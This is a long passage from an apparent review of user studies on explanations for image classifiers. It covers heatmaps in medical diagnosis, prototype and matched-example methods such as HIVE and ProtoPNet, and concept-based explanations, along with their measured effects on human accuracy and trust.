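The models in these experiments were reasonably accurate. Explanations might help more when a model is systematically wrong, and the US Food and Drug Administration has called for the logic of medical AI to be transparent, partly so that clinicians can review it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this idea in an experiment published in 2023, which Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

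The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They did this for two patients without AI, then for six with a model's ratings. Three sets of ratings came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the X-ray.

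Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from there, in percentage points.

| Model | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased ratings hurt clinicians' performance much more than the standard ratings helped it, and the heatmaps hardly changed this. The estimated benefit of heatmaps under biased advice was 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done better with no AI. With the standard model, the heatmap group was 1.5 points ahead, which is also a small difference compared with the uncertainty in both figures.

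The two cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could have slightly distorted the comparison with the baseline. This does not affect the comparison between people with and without heatmaps, because they were randomly assigned to those groups.

For patients over 80, the heatmaps could highlight areas of low bone density, which have no bearing on pneumonia. To use this clue, a clinician had to infer that the model was reacting to age and then set its rating aside. Jabbour says the heatmaps failed because clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The clinicians were also trying to diagnose patients rather than inspect a model, and three biased cases gave them little chance to notice a pattern.

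### Boxes or comparison cases

Explanations made more difference in a 2022 online experiment in which 132 radiologists and 88 American physicians from internal or emergency medicine read chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis and an explanation. For some physicians, the explanation was boxes around the relevant parts of the X-ray, with short labels. For others, it was a typical X-ray of the suggested condition, shown next to the patient's. Each physician read eight cases, six with correct advice and two, chosen at random, with wrong advice.

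Radiologists drew the boxes, so these were not saliency maps in the strict sense. Radiologists also picked the comparison cases and wrote the advice, which participants thought came from an AI tool. The experiment therefore tests how physicians use good highlighting, whether or not a current attribution method could produce it.

| Advice | Boxes | Comparison case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
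| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

With correct advice, physicians made significantly more correct diagnoses when they saw boxes. With wrong advice there was no significant difference, though only a quarter of the readings were of this kind and the test had little power. If both gaps in the table are real, boxes give the better overall result whenever the share $p$ of correct advice satisfies

$$7.5\,p > 2.5\,(1-p), \qquad \text{that is, } p > 0.25.$$

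Any model worth installing would pass that threshold, but the threshold weights all mistakes equally. A hospital that cares mainly about the model's errors would look at the second row.

The advantage of boxes varied a lot between cases. With correct advice about a rib fracture, 64% of physicians gave the right diagnosis when a box marked the place, and 46% when they had a typical fracture for comparison. For a collapsed right lung, the figure was 97% with either explanation. Fractures can be small and easy to miss, so the box probably removed most of the difficulty by showing physicians where to look. The advantage also depended on experience, which is harder to explain. Radiologists did better with boxes only when the supposed AI's stated confidence was low, and the other physicians only when it was high.

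Whether the advice was right mattered far more than how it was explained. Each of the eight cases came with correct advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others, and wrong advice lowered scores by 69 points with boxes and 59 with comparison cases. The table can't show whether either explanation is better than none, because every physician saw one or the other and none recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice. In earlier research on chest X-rays, marking the image led to better decisions than unexplained advice when the advice was correct.

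Heatmaps from real networks may do less well than these boxes. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that heatmaps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays. A reader who follows such a map may look in the wrong place even when the network's diagnosis is right.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also reports a gain, but again all the advice in the experiment was correct. The result shows that explanations can make people more willing to accept good advice. The experiment could not show whether they make people equally willing to accept bad advice.

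Results across medicine as a whole are mixed. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, used a wide definition of explanation and found 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

### The look of the map and the reader's experience

Sayres and colleagues used one kind of heatmap for everyone. Famiglini and colleagues (2024) varied the map's appearance in an experiment where radiologists diagnosed bone fractures. Some maps showed fine detail and others showed broad areas. Some had the usual heatmap colours, while others used red or blue depending on whether a fracture was present.

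Müller, who summarises the results, reports that more experienced radiologists made more accurate diagnoses with detailed maps than with coarse ones, while the colours made no difference to them. Less experienced radiologists were more accurate with ordinary colours than with the red and blue scheme, regardless of the level of detail.

One possible explanation is that experienced radiologists already know roughly where to look and may gain only from a map that picks out the fracture line, while beginners may be distracted by having to decode a second colour scheme. This is a guess, and results that hold in only one subgroup often fail to replicate. Müller also lists the study only as a comparison of maps with each other. It can help a designer who has already decided to show a map, but it is not evidence that the best of these maps is better than the model's answer alone.

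### Confidence, trust and reading time

Professionals' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it improves their work. In the review that covers the brain-tumour experiment, one of the better studies surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for understandability and trust, but it did not measure their diagnoses. Another 2024 review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found that explanations were associated with greater trust in four of seven imaging studies and had little or no effect in two, while the result of the other was unclear. In one online experiment from that review, pathologists saw which areas of an image had led to a prediction with high or low confidence. About 70% agreed that this increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed.

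More trust is only an improvement if the advice is right. In the chest X-ray experiment, the researchers measured trust by how quickly physicians aligned their diagnosis with the advice. Boxes increased this trust whether the advice was right or wrong. The physicians did not seem to notice, as the type of explanation did not significantly affect their confidence in the diagnosis or how useful they found the advice.

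Explanations can also lower trust for good reason. In the wider review of medical decisions, clinicians' trust fell in three studies, rose in four and did not change in three. Some of the falls occurred when the system explained incorrect advice, which clinicians should trust less.

Interviews with radiologists in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), an observational study of cancer staging, suggest how this can happen. One type of explanation let the radiologists check the individual lesions that the system had found. Their confidence rose when the lesions matched what they saw and fell when the explanation exposed an error. The explanation was less useful for judging the overall stage of the cancer, because it did not show how the system had got from the lesions to the stage.

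Maps do not reliably save time either. The ophthalmologists graded more slowly with either form of help than without it, although they felt more confident. They sped up as the experiment went on, most of all with heatmaps, so unfamiliarity probably caused part of the delay. In the chest X-ray experiment, when the advice was correct, physicians spent about 19 seconds with boxes and 23 seconds with a comparison case. Nobody in that experiment had the advice alone, which might have been quicker still.

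## Do prototypes and matched examples work better than saliency maps?

Prototypes and example images give the viewer something to compare the photograph with, which heatmaps do not. In the experiment by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, whole example images worked better than heatmaps for everyday objects but misled people about dog breeds. Comparing single parts might make small differences between breeds easier to see, but prototypes have so far had no consistent advantage over heatmaps in user studies. Boxes around matching patches have helped people catch more of a network's mistakes about birds, but also led them to reject more correct labels.

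### Heatmaps and prototypes on the same tasks

The most direct comparison is *HIVE*, by Kim and colleagues (a different group from the one that devised concept activation vectors). They ran 19 studies, each testing one kind of explanation on one task with 50 crowd workers.

Kim and colleagues tested four methods on the CUB birds, and two of them on ImageNet as well. Those two, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. BagNet is a network that scores small regions of the image separately and adds up the scores for each class. The other two methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, use prototypes. ProtoTree is a decision tree with a prototype at each fork, and the branch a photograph takes depends on whether some part of it resembles that prototype closely enough.

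In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. The table shows how often they thought it was more likely right than wrong.

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
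| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

People accepted most of the wrong predictions with every method. On birds, people shown ProtoPNet explanations accepted wrong predictions 13.6 percentage points less often than people shown Grad-CAM, and accepted right ones about as often. That gap is about twice its standard error, judging from the published spreads, so it is probably not due to chance. ProtoTree was hardly more informative than Grad-CAM.

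Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance rates to confirmation bias, meaning that people look for reasons to believe a prediction once they have an explanation for it. Some participants might have believed the predictions anyway, but the study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell how many.

### Choosing among four predictions

In the distinction task, participants saw four labels for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and chose the label they thought was correct. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy. Seeing four explanations at once should make it harder to be persuaded by any single one.

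Kim and colleagues hid the class names in both tasks. If participants had seen the names, they could have recognised the object in an ImageNet photograph and picked the right label without looking at the explanations. The researchers also hid the names of the 200 bird species, although few people know that many.

| Birds | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
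| Network wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not tested | not tested |

With Grad-CAM, people found the correct species 71.2% of the time when the network was right but 26.4% when it was wrong, which is close to guessing. On ImageNet, the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%.

A possible reason is that the maps gave people some idea of the network's answer but almost none of whether it was correct. When the same studies asked participants which label the network had chosen, those with Grad-CAM were right 53.6% of the time on misclassified birds.

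This also complicates the comparison with prototypes. People using Grad-CAM did 17 points better than people using ProtoPNet on photographs that the network had classified correctly. The correct label for those photographs is also the network's prediction, so people could succeed just by spotting which map seemed to match that prediction. People using ProtoPNet might have done better on photographs that the network got wrong, but no study tested this.

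*HIVE* compares participants' results with chance because it hides the names. Without names or explanations, the four options would have looked identical, and participants could only have guessed. In practice, people usually see the label and often a confidence score, and both can help them. *HIVE* therefore shows how much people can get from an explanation alone, which may be more than the explanation adds to an ordinary display.

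### Simplified prototypes

ProtoPNet's full explanation of one bird label has ten prototypes, the photographs they came from, ten heatmaps, ten similarity scores and the weights that multiply them. Kim and colleagues found in pilot studies that they had to leave most of this out. Participants saw the matched regions side by side, without the network's scores, and rated how similar they looked. Even so, the ProtoPNet studies took 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as the Grad-CAM studies.

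The researchers simplified ProtoTree even more. The full tree has 511 forks, and a prediction can take up to ten steps. Participants saw the network's decisions up to the last two forks, then judged whether each of the two remaining prototypes was present in the photograph. Their two answers led to one of four species. If the two judgements were independent and equally difficult, a final score of 33.8% would mean that participants got each one right only about 58% of the time, because $0.58^2 \approx 0.34$.

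Participants answered 86.5% of the practice questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so they understood decision trees. They seem to have had trouble with the prototypes. Their similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores, and their ratings of ProtoPNet's matches did not significantly agree with the network either. However, the published p-values imply that each ProtoPNet test used only about ten data points, so these tests could easily have missed moderate agreement.

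Participants still wanted explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a network without explanations would have to be before they would choose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk ones, such as driving.

### When the network and the eye disagree

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed how far ProtoPNet's measure of similarity can differ from the similarity a person sees, though the study had no human participants.

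In one experiment, they took a correctly classified bird whose head matched a stored head. They then looked for a small change to the pixels that would make the network find the stored head somewhere else, such as on the bird's stomach. The search maximised

$$(\text{average similarity on the stomach}) - (\text{average similarity on the head})$$

while changing no pixel by more than 8/255 of its range, which is too little for people to notice. The network still gave the altered photographs the right label, but its explanation now matched a head with a stomach.

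Hoffmann and colleagues repeated this on 200 photographs for each of two networks. For each photograph, they tried to move the five best-matching prototypes to an arbitrary new place and counted a success if at least one moved. They succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93.0% with the other. Training the networks to resist such changes cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 percentage points.

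These altered photographs would not occur by accident. The second experiment is more realistic because it uses JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller but slightly distorts the images. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if a hospital or museum collected its images from different sources. The networks learned to use the distortions. They classified about 81% of the test photographs correctly when these were compressed in the same way, but only 45% to 50% of the original ones.

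The prototype displays gave viewers no useful sign that image compression had contributed to the score. Viewers would see part of one bird matched with a similar part of another. Heatmaps have the same weakness when a network relies on blur.

Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, mostly fixed the accuracy problem. With one type of network, accuracy was then 76.3% on original photographs and 74.7% on compressed ones. The similarity scores also became more stable, but not completely stable.

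### Following the calculation

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argue that *HIVE* was not a fair test of prototypes. *HIVE* asked people to rate vague qualities on a scale, which they may use differently. It assumed that each prototype made sense on its own, although some mark only background. It also sorted prototypes by class and hid their scores, whereas the network combines the scores of all its prototypes. It marked prototypes with rectangles, which can include parts of the bird that the network did not respond to.

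Davoodi and colleagues replaced the ratings with three simpler experiments. They trained six prototype methods on birds, cars and a small set of animal photographs from ImageNet, and outlined the regions with the strongest response instead of drawing rectangles.

In the first task, crowd workers compared two prototypes and chose the one that marked a relevant, identifying part of the animal or car. They could also answer "both" or "none". In the second, they compared two matches, with the same options, and chose the one in which the prototype and the region it had matched showed similar things. In the third, they looked at the ten most active prototypes for an image and guessed which label the network had given it.

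| Method | Prototype makes sense | Match looks similar | Network's label predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

The results in the middle column support *HIVE*'s finding, though people were asked a different kind of question. Even with TesNet, they accepted fewer than half of the matches, although they thought nearly all of its prototypes made sense on their own.

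Davoodi and colleagues suggest that this is because the network only needs to find a photograph closer to the right class than to the others to classify it correctly. If a photograph of a fox lies at a distance of 10 from the fox prototype and at 12 or more from all the others, the label will be "fox", even if 10 is too far for a person to see any resemblance. They noticed this with a version of TesNet that had one prototype for each of seven groups of animals. It was about 88% accurate, although its prototypes looked very unlike the regions they matched.

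The high scores in the last column are weaker evidence than they seem, because participants could find the answer without looking at the birds. Each prototype came with its class number and its strength relative to the top prototype. Participants were told to look at the class numbers, and that the network would choose according to how similar and how frequent the prototypes were. They could therefore answer by picking the number that came up most. This label leakage also explains the low score for ProtoPool, whose prototypes each belong to several classes.

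The test also included only images whose top ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. For ProtoPool on birds, this was true of 12% of decisions. People can evidently follow ProtoPNet's calculation when they see its main steps, but someone who thinks most of the matches look wrong has little basis for judging whether the answer is right.

### Boxes around matching patches

Another approach shows whole training images and marks the patches that match the input. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) built two classifiers that work this way, CHM-Corr and EMD-Corr, in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*.

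CHM-Corr starts with the 50 training images closest to the input. It divides the input into 49 patches, finds the corresponding patch in each training image, and keeps the five most similar pairs among the patches that seem important. The score of a training image $G$ for the input $Q$ is

$$D(Q, G) = \sum_{l=1}^{5} \cos(q_l, g_l),$$

where $q_l$ and $g_l$ are the network's descriptions of the two patches in a pair, and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. The classifier reorders the 50 images by this score, and the most common class among the first 20 becomes the label. The viewer sees up to five images of that class, with boxes around the matching patches. EMD-Corr differs mainly in how it pairs the patches.

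The researchers tested these explanations with 709 people, about 60 for each combination of display and image collection. As in the earlier experiment with dogs, participants saw a label and a confidence score and decided whether the label was right. Half the labels were wrong. One group saw labels from an ordinary ResNet-50 with no explanation, and another saw ordinary nearest neighbours. Two more groups saw the examples from CHM-Corr and EMD-Corr without the boxes.

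| Display | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 81.6% | 65.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.8% | 64.8% |
| CHM-Corr examples, no boxes | 77.6% | 65.7% |
| CHM-Corr examples with boxes | 77.2% | 69.7% |
| EMD-Corr examples, no boxes | 77.7% | 64.1% |
| EMD-Corr examples with boxes | 78.9% | 67.6% |

On bird images, the boxes raised accuracy by about 4 points over the same examples without boxes, a significant improvement for both classifiers. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and people who saw no explanation did best. People already know what most everyday objects look like, so they may need less help noticing the details.

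Comparisons with the no-explanation group are less certain because that group judged a different classifier's labels on different images. That classifier's mistakes may have been easier to spot on ImageNet. The comparison between examples with and without boxes avoids most of this problem.

The boxes may help partly by exposing bad evidence. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people grow suspicious when a box marks background. The researchers also found that the examples in these displays were more varied than ordinary nearest neighbours, which often look so much like the input that they make a wrong label seem right. Both classifiers mislabelled one bird of the genus *Sayornis* as an "olive-sided flycatcher". All four people shown nearest neighbours accepted the label, while all three shown CHM-Corr's boxes rejected it.

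The researchers also estimated the accuracy of a team in which the network decides the images it is confident about and people decide the rest. On ImageNet, the team was 2.5 points more accurate than the network alone, whether people saw CHM-Corr explanations or no explanation. On birds, the team gained 0.8 points with CHM-Corr and 0.1 points with no explanation.

### Letting people steer the classifier

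Someone who sees a box on the background might want to know how the classifier would label the image if it ignored that patch. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) added this option to CHM-Corr. Users choose which of the 49 patches the classifier can use and immediately see the new label and examples. In one case, the classifier used only the patches on a cardinal's body and labelled it a summer tanager. When a user added the beak, the label changed to cardinal.

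Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether the classifier's original label was right. They were correct 72.7% of the time with the fixed explanation and 73.6% with the interactive one, a difference that was not significant. They rejected about 60% of the wrong labels with either version.

The users seem to have treated a stable answer as a reliable one. They rejected a wrong label 52.6% of the time when it stayed the same after they changed the patches, compared with 65.4% when the classifier switched to the right label. Most of the birds were already large and well centred, so there was often little to gain from directing the classifier elsewhere. The tool might be more useful for cluttered scenes.

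### Examples from several likely classes

Most displays of examples show only the class the network predicted, so a viewer may not realise that another species looks nearly the same. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed one example from each of the five most probable classes instead of five from the top class. A viewer checking the label "Caspian tern" also sees an elegant tern and can compare the two.

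Sixty people without special training each judged 30 bird labels. Average accuracy was 64.6% with examples from five classes and 54.6% with examples from the top class only. The people who saw five classes rejected more than twice as many wrong labels, but they also rejected more correct ones.

That trade-off makes the usual test a poor guide to everyday use. Half of the labels in the test are wrong, but the bird classifiers in these experiments were right on 83% to 89% of all test photographs. The scores in the last column of this table are calculated by assuming that 85% of the labels are right and that people accept right labels and reject wrong ones at the same rates as in the experiments.

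| Display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Score if 85% of labels are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% | 82.6% |
| CHM-Corr with boxes | 86.0% | 53.5% | 81.1% |
| Five examples, predicted class | 91.0% | 22.3% | 80.7% |
| Five examples, five classes | 79.8% | 49.3% | 75.2% |

The first two rows come from the 2022 experiment and the last two from *PCNN*, so comparisons within each pair are more reliable than comparisons between them. In both pairs, the display that did better on the balanced test does worse on the realistic mix. A person who accepted every label without looking would score 85% on that mix, which is higher than the score for any of the displays.

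Still, greater suspicion alone does not explain the improvement in spotting errors. If people shown five classes had simply rejected more labels at random, until they accepted only 79.8% of the right ones, they would have rejected about 32% of the wrong ones. They actually rejected 49.3%. Such a display makes sense where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, or where people check only the labels that the network assigns with low confidence.

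### Prototype studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods try to make prototypes purer, so that each one stands for a single recognisable thing. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, do this without retraining the classifier. They multiply the network's feature values $v$ by a matrix $U$, which they choose so that where one feature responds strongly, the others respond little. The final layer, with weights $A$, then reverses the change:

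$$(AU^{-1})(Uv) = Av.$$

The network's outputs therefore stay the same, and each feature gets its own set of example images. The researchers compare these examples with Grad-CAM and LRP heatmaps of the same photographs and argue that the examples explain the prediction more precisely.

A year later, *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) replaced the training images with pictures from an image generator, which could be useful when the training data are private. Participants saw an image and two sets of prototypes, one based on classes that the network responded to strongly and one based on random classes, and chose the set that better matched the image. On ImageNet, they chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 57% for *EPIC* and 59% for a related method, InfoDisent. Guessing would give 50%. The published spreads suggest that the three figures were not all calculated in the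 same way, so the ranking is uncertain. Borycki and colleagues don't give the number of participants, and each question used only three ImageNet photographs. In the rest of the study, participants gave ratings and preferences.

In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) tried to learn parts that keep the same meaning across images. Their method works on DINOv2, a vision transformer, and assigns every region of an image to one of 1,024 learned parts, such as a wheel or a dog's nose, with at most 16 parts in any image. In an automatic test of finding the same part in other photographs, it did better than comparable methods on most measures. They also report that a user study confirmed that its parts are more consistent across images than concepts learned with the help of language. Consistent parts should be easier to recognise, but a person who recognises all of them may still not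 know whether the label is right.

Another recent user study, *Tell me why* (2025), collected only judgements of the prototypes themselves. People looked at 50 images for each prototype and found that, on average, 86% of the images showed the same kind of thing, such as a bird's breast or a beak. One prototype responded to text in the photographs, such as a signature, which may be a spurious cue. The researchers did not test whether someone who saw that prototype in the explanation of a single prediction would have noticed that it responded to text.

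## Do concept explanations help people understand a classifier?

As with prototypes, a viewer may recognise a concept as "wheels" without knowing whether wheels count for or against the label "school bus", or how strongly. Most recent user studies have tested only whether people recognise the concepts. A few have tested whether people learn anything about the classifier, with mixed results. In one experiment, people learned far more from a plain grid of sorted images than from concepts an algorithm had discovered.

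### Can people tell what a concept is?

With CRAFT and similar methods, the viewer has to work out what each concept is. Researchers mainly use three tests to check whether people can do this.

In an intruder test, participants see several images and pick out the one that doesn't show the same concept as the others. In a matching test, they see an example of a concept and choose which of several other images, or sets of images, shows the same concept. In a naming test, they describe the concept in a word or two. If a concept is clear, different people should describe it in similar words and use different words for other concepts. To measure this, a program turns each description into a list of numbers and compares the lists, giving identical descriptions a similarity of 1.

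*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) used all three tests on LCBM, a network that learns its own concepts while it learns to classify. Each of 72 participants answered 18 questions, half about LCBM's concepts and half about those of BotCL, an earlier network. In the intruder test, participants chose among five images, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. In the matching test, they saw four images of a concept and looked for another image of it.

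People did better on all three tests with LCBM than with BotCL, the only method it was compared with. Their accuracy was up to 25 percentage points higher at finding the intruder and up to 64 points higher at matching, and the similarity of the names they gave was up to 0.35 higher. These are the largest differences, so typical ones were smaller. The test images came from the seven photographs that activated each concept most strongly, and concepts may be harder to recognise in photographs that activate them less.

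LCBM is also a good example of why recognising concepts isn't enough. It scores each class $i$ by

$$\text{score}_i(x) = \sum_j w_{ij}(x)\,c_j,$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the network detects concept $j$ in image $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The network computes the weights $w_{ij}(x)$ afresh for each image, so a concept can count in favour of a class in one photograph and against it in another. For a photograph of a turtle, LCBM detected a reptile concept and a water concept, but also, wrongly, a concept that stood for trucks. The truck concept counted against the label "turtle". A person could recognise all three concepts and still be unable to predict this.

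### Recognisable to whom, and why?

*ConEx*, by Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), used a matching test to compare three methods of finding concepts. Each of the 58 participants saw 15 ImageNet photographs, each with one concept highlighted, and chose the best match from five candidate concepts of the same class. They also said which concepts they could recognise and named them.

| Method | Right concept chosen | Concepts called recognisable | Similarity of names for the same concept | Similarity of names for different concepts |
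|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

Participants could select up to three candidates, so guessing might score from 20% to 60%, depending on how the researchers counted multiple choices. This makes it unclear how far above chance any of the methods was, but the differences between the methods are large and statistically significant.

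People's impressions were a poor guide to how well they could match the concepts. They called more of MCD's concepts recognisable than ACE's, but matched far fewer of them correctly. People also barely told ACE's and MCD's concepts apart when naming them. Their descriptions of the same concept were only 0.07 or 0.08 more similar than their descriptions of different concepts, compared with 0.24 for ConEx.

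ConEx has an advantage in such a test because its concepts start out as words. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as a long, sharp beak for a green heron, and a segmentation program searches for them in photographs of that class. ConEx keeps the attributes that occur often enough and cover enough of the object. Concepts chosen this way are easy to recognise, but they may miss spurious cues. For example, a list of a wolf's attributes is unlikely to include the snow behind it, even if the classifier relies on that snow.

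*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) uses a language model to give low scores to concepts that describe the background, then removes the low-scoring concepts. Thirty-nine volunteers rated explanations from 1 to 5, partly on whether the concepts were causally linked to the label, and gave the filtered explanations the highest ratings. Gong and colleagues build a new classifier from the remaining concepts, so the explanations do describe the classifier that people see. But the filter removes evidence of whether the original network had learned to use backgrounds.

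In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues tried to improve MCD, the method with the lowest matching score in the table. MCD divides an image along the network's coarse grid, so its concepts appear as blocks that often cut across the edges of objects. The new version, HU-MCD, uses a segmentation program to cut each image into meaningful pieces, such as a car's tyre, and then groups the pieces that the network represents similarly. Filling the area around a piece with grey could affect the network, so the researchers instead adapt the network's layers to ignore everything outside the piece.

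In experiments that included human participants, Grobrügge and colleagues found HU-MCD's concepts more understandable than those of existing methods. Like MCD, HU-MCD measures how much of the network's evidence for a class the concepts cover. In one example, this completeness score is 0.66, so a viewer could recognise every concept in the display and still miss about a third of what the network's final layer uses for the class.

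Some studies collect ratings without testing recognition. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a network in which the concepts' contributions add up exactly to each logit. In one photograph of a school bus, for example, yellow contributed 4.3% of the logit. In the user study, 38 volunteers saw the ten images that most activated each concept and rated how interpretable the concept was on a five-point scale. They rated FaCT's concepts far higher than the individual feature maps of a similar network.

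Heatmaps that marked the concept in each image raised the ratings of concepts from early layers by about half a point on average. Without a heatmap, for example, ten pictures that each contain an upward curve may seem to have nothing in common. However, the published comparison covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without heatmaps. Each of the ten rating groups had about four people, so some of these low scores were probably due to chance, and new raters might have given higher scores even without heatmaps.

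FaCT's explanations contain information about the network's decisions. For example, when the network labelled a basketball picture "volleyball", the explanation showed that concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs had supported both "basketball" and "volleyball". This seems useful for understanding the mistake, but the volunteers rated only the concepts and weren't asked to explain or predict any of the network's labels.

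### How many concepts can people use?

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested whether people can work with explanations whose concepts are already named. These explanations add up points for each concept. Suppose a bed adds 3 points to "bedroom" and a sofa adds 2 points to "living room". For a photograph with both, the explanation gives "bedroom", but someone who overlooks the bed will get "living room".

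The 125 participants, recruited through a crowdsourcing site, each looked at ten photographs. Some received a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked those they could see. As they ticked, the display added up the points for four possible scenes. They then chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. Another group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts in the image recognised | Median time per image | Network's answer predicted |
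|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

With longer lists, people took more time and missed more of the concepts. Their predictions were hardly better than with example images. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 4.8-point difference between 8 concepts and example images has a standard error of roughly 7 points, based on the published spreads, so it could easily be due to chance.

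To measure accuracy with concept explanations, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated which scene had the most points based on the concepts each participant ticked, and did not use the participant's own final answer. They chose only photographs for which the correct ticks would lead to the network's answer, so every error came from misjudging which concepts were present. The experiment had no group without explanations, and such a group might also have done well, since the network's answer is often the scene in the picture.

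After seeing how many of the network's predictions each version explained correctly, participants chose how many concepts they wanted an explanation to have. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend at most 32. The original concept bottleneck model for birds uses 112, and some other systems use more than a thousand.

The limit of 32 concepts reflects people's preferences more than a measured sharp drop in performance. Recognition fell by 10.7 points between 8 and 16 concepts but by only 4.2 between 16 and 32, and predictions barely changed. The recognition task did not test anyone with 64 concepts. The results suggest that an explanation with 8 concepts is about as informative in practice as one with 32, and much quicker to read.

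### The same network can get different explanations

Methods that use named concepts need a probe dataset, which is a collection of images in which people have labelled those concepts. It is usually different from the network's training data. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier with two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, and got very different results.

| Scene | Main concepts with ADE20k | Main concepts with Pascal |
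|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The network was the same in both columns. A person who saw only the Pascal explanation might conclude that the network partly uses dogs to recognise corn fields, and suspect a spurious cue. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's, so the method drew on very different images in each case.

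Concept activation vectors also varied between datasets. For 32 concepts that were common enough in the two datasets, the researchers computed one vector from each. Both vectors usually detected the concept fairly well, but the average cosine of the angle between them was below 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles. Vectors this different could easily give a concept different scores for the same class.

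Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether classifiers use these concepts. They trained simple classifiers to detect the concepts from a standard network's features and compared the results with those for whole classes. Median average precision (higher is better) was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For the bird collection, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to detect than bathrooms. A network seems unlikely to recognize a bathroom by first detecting a toilet if it is better at detecting bathrooms.

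Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset (the images used to compute the explanation) that is similar to the training data, and concepts that are easier to learn than the classes. Both are hard to arrange because few datasets have labelled concepts. The danger for users is that an explanation can be clear even when it partly reflects the choice of probe images.

### Synthetic animals with planted biases

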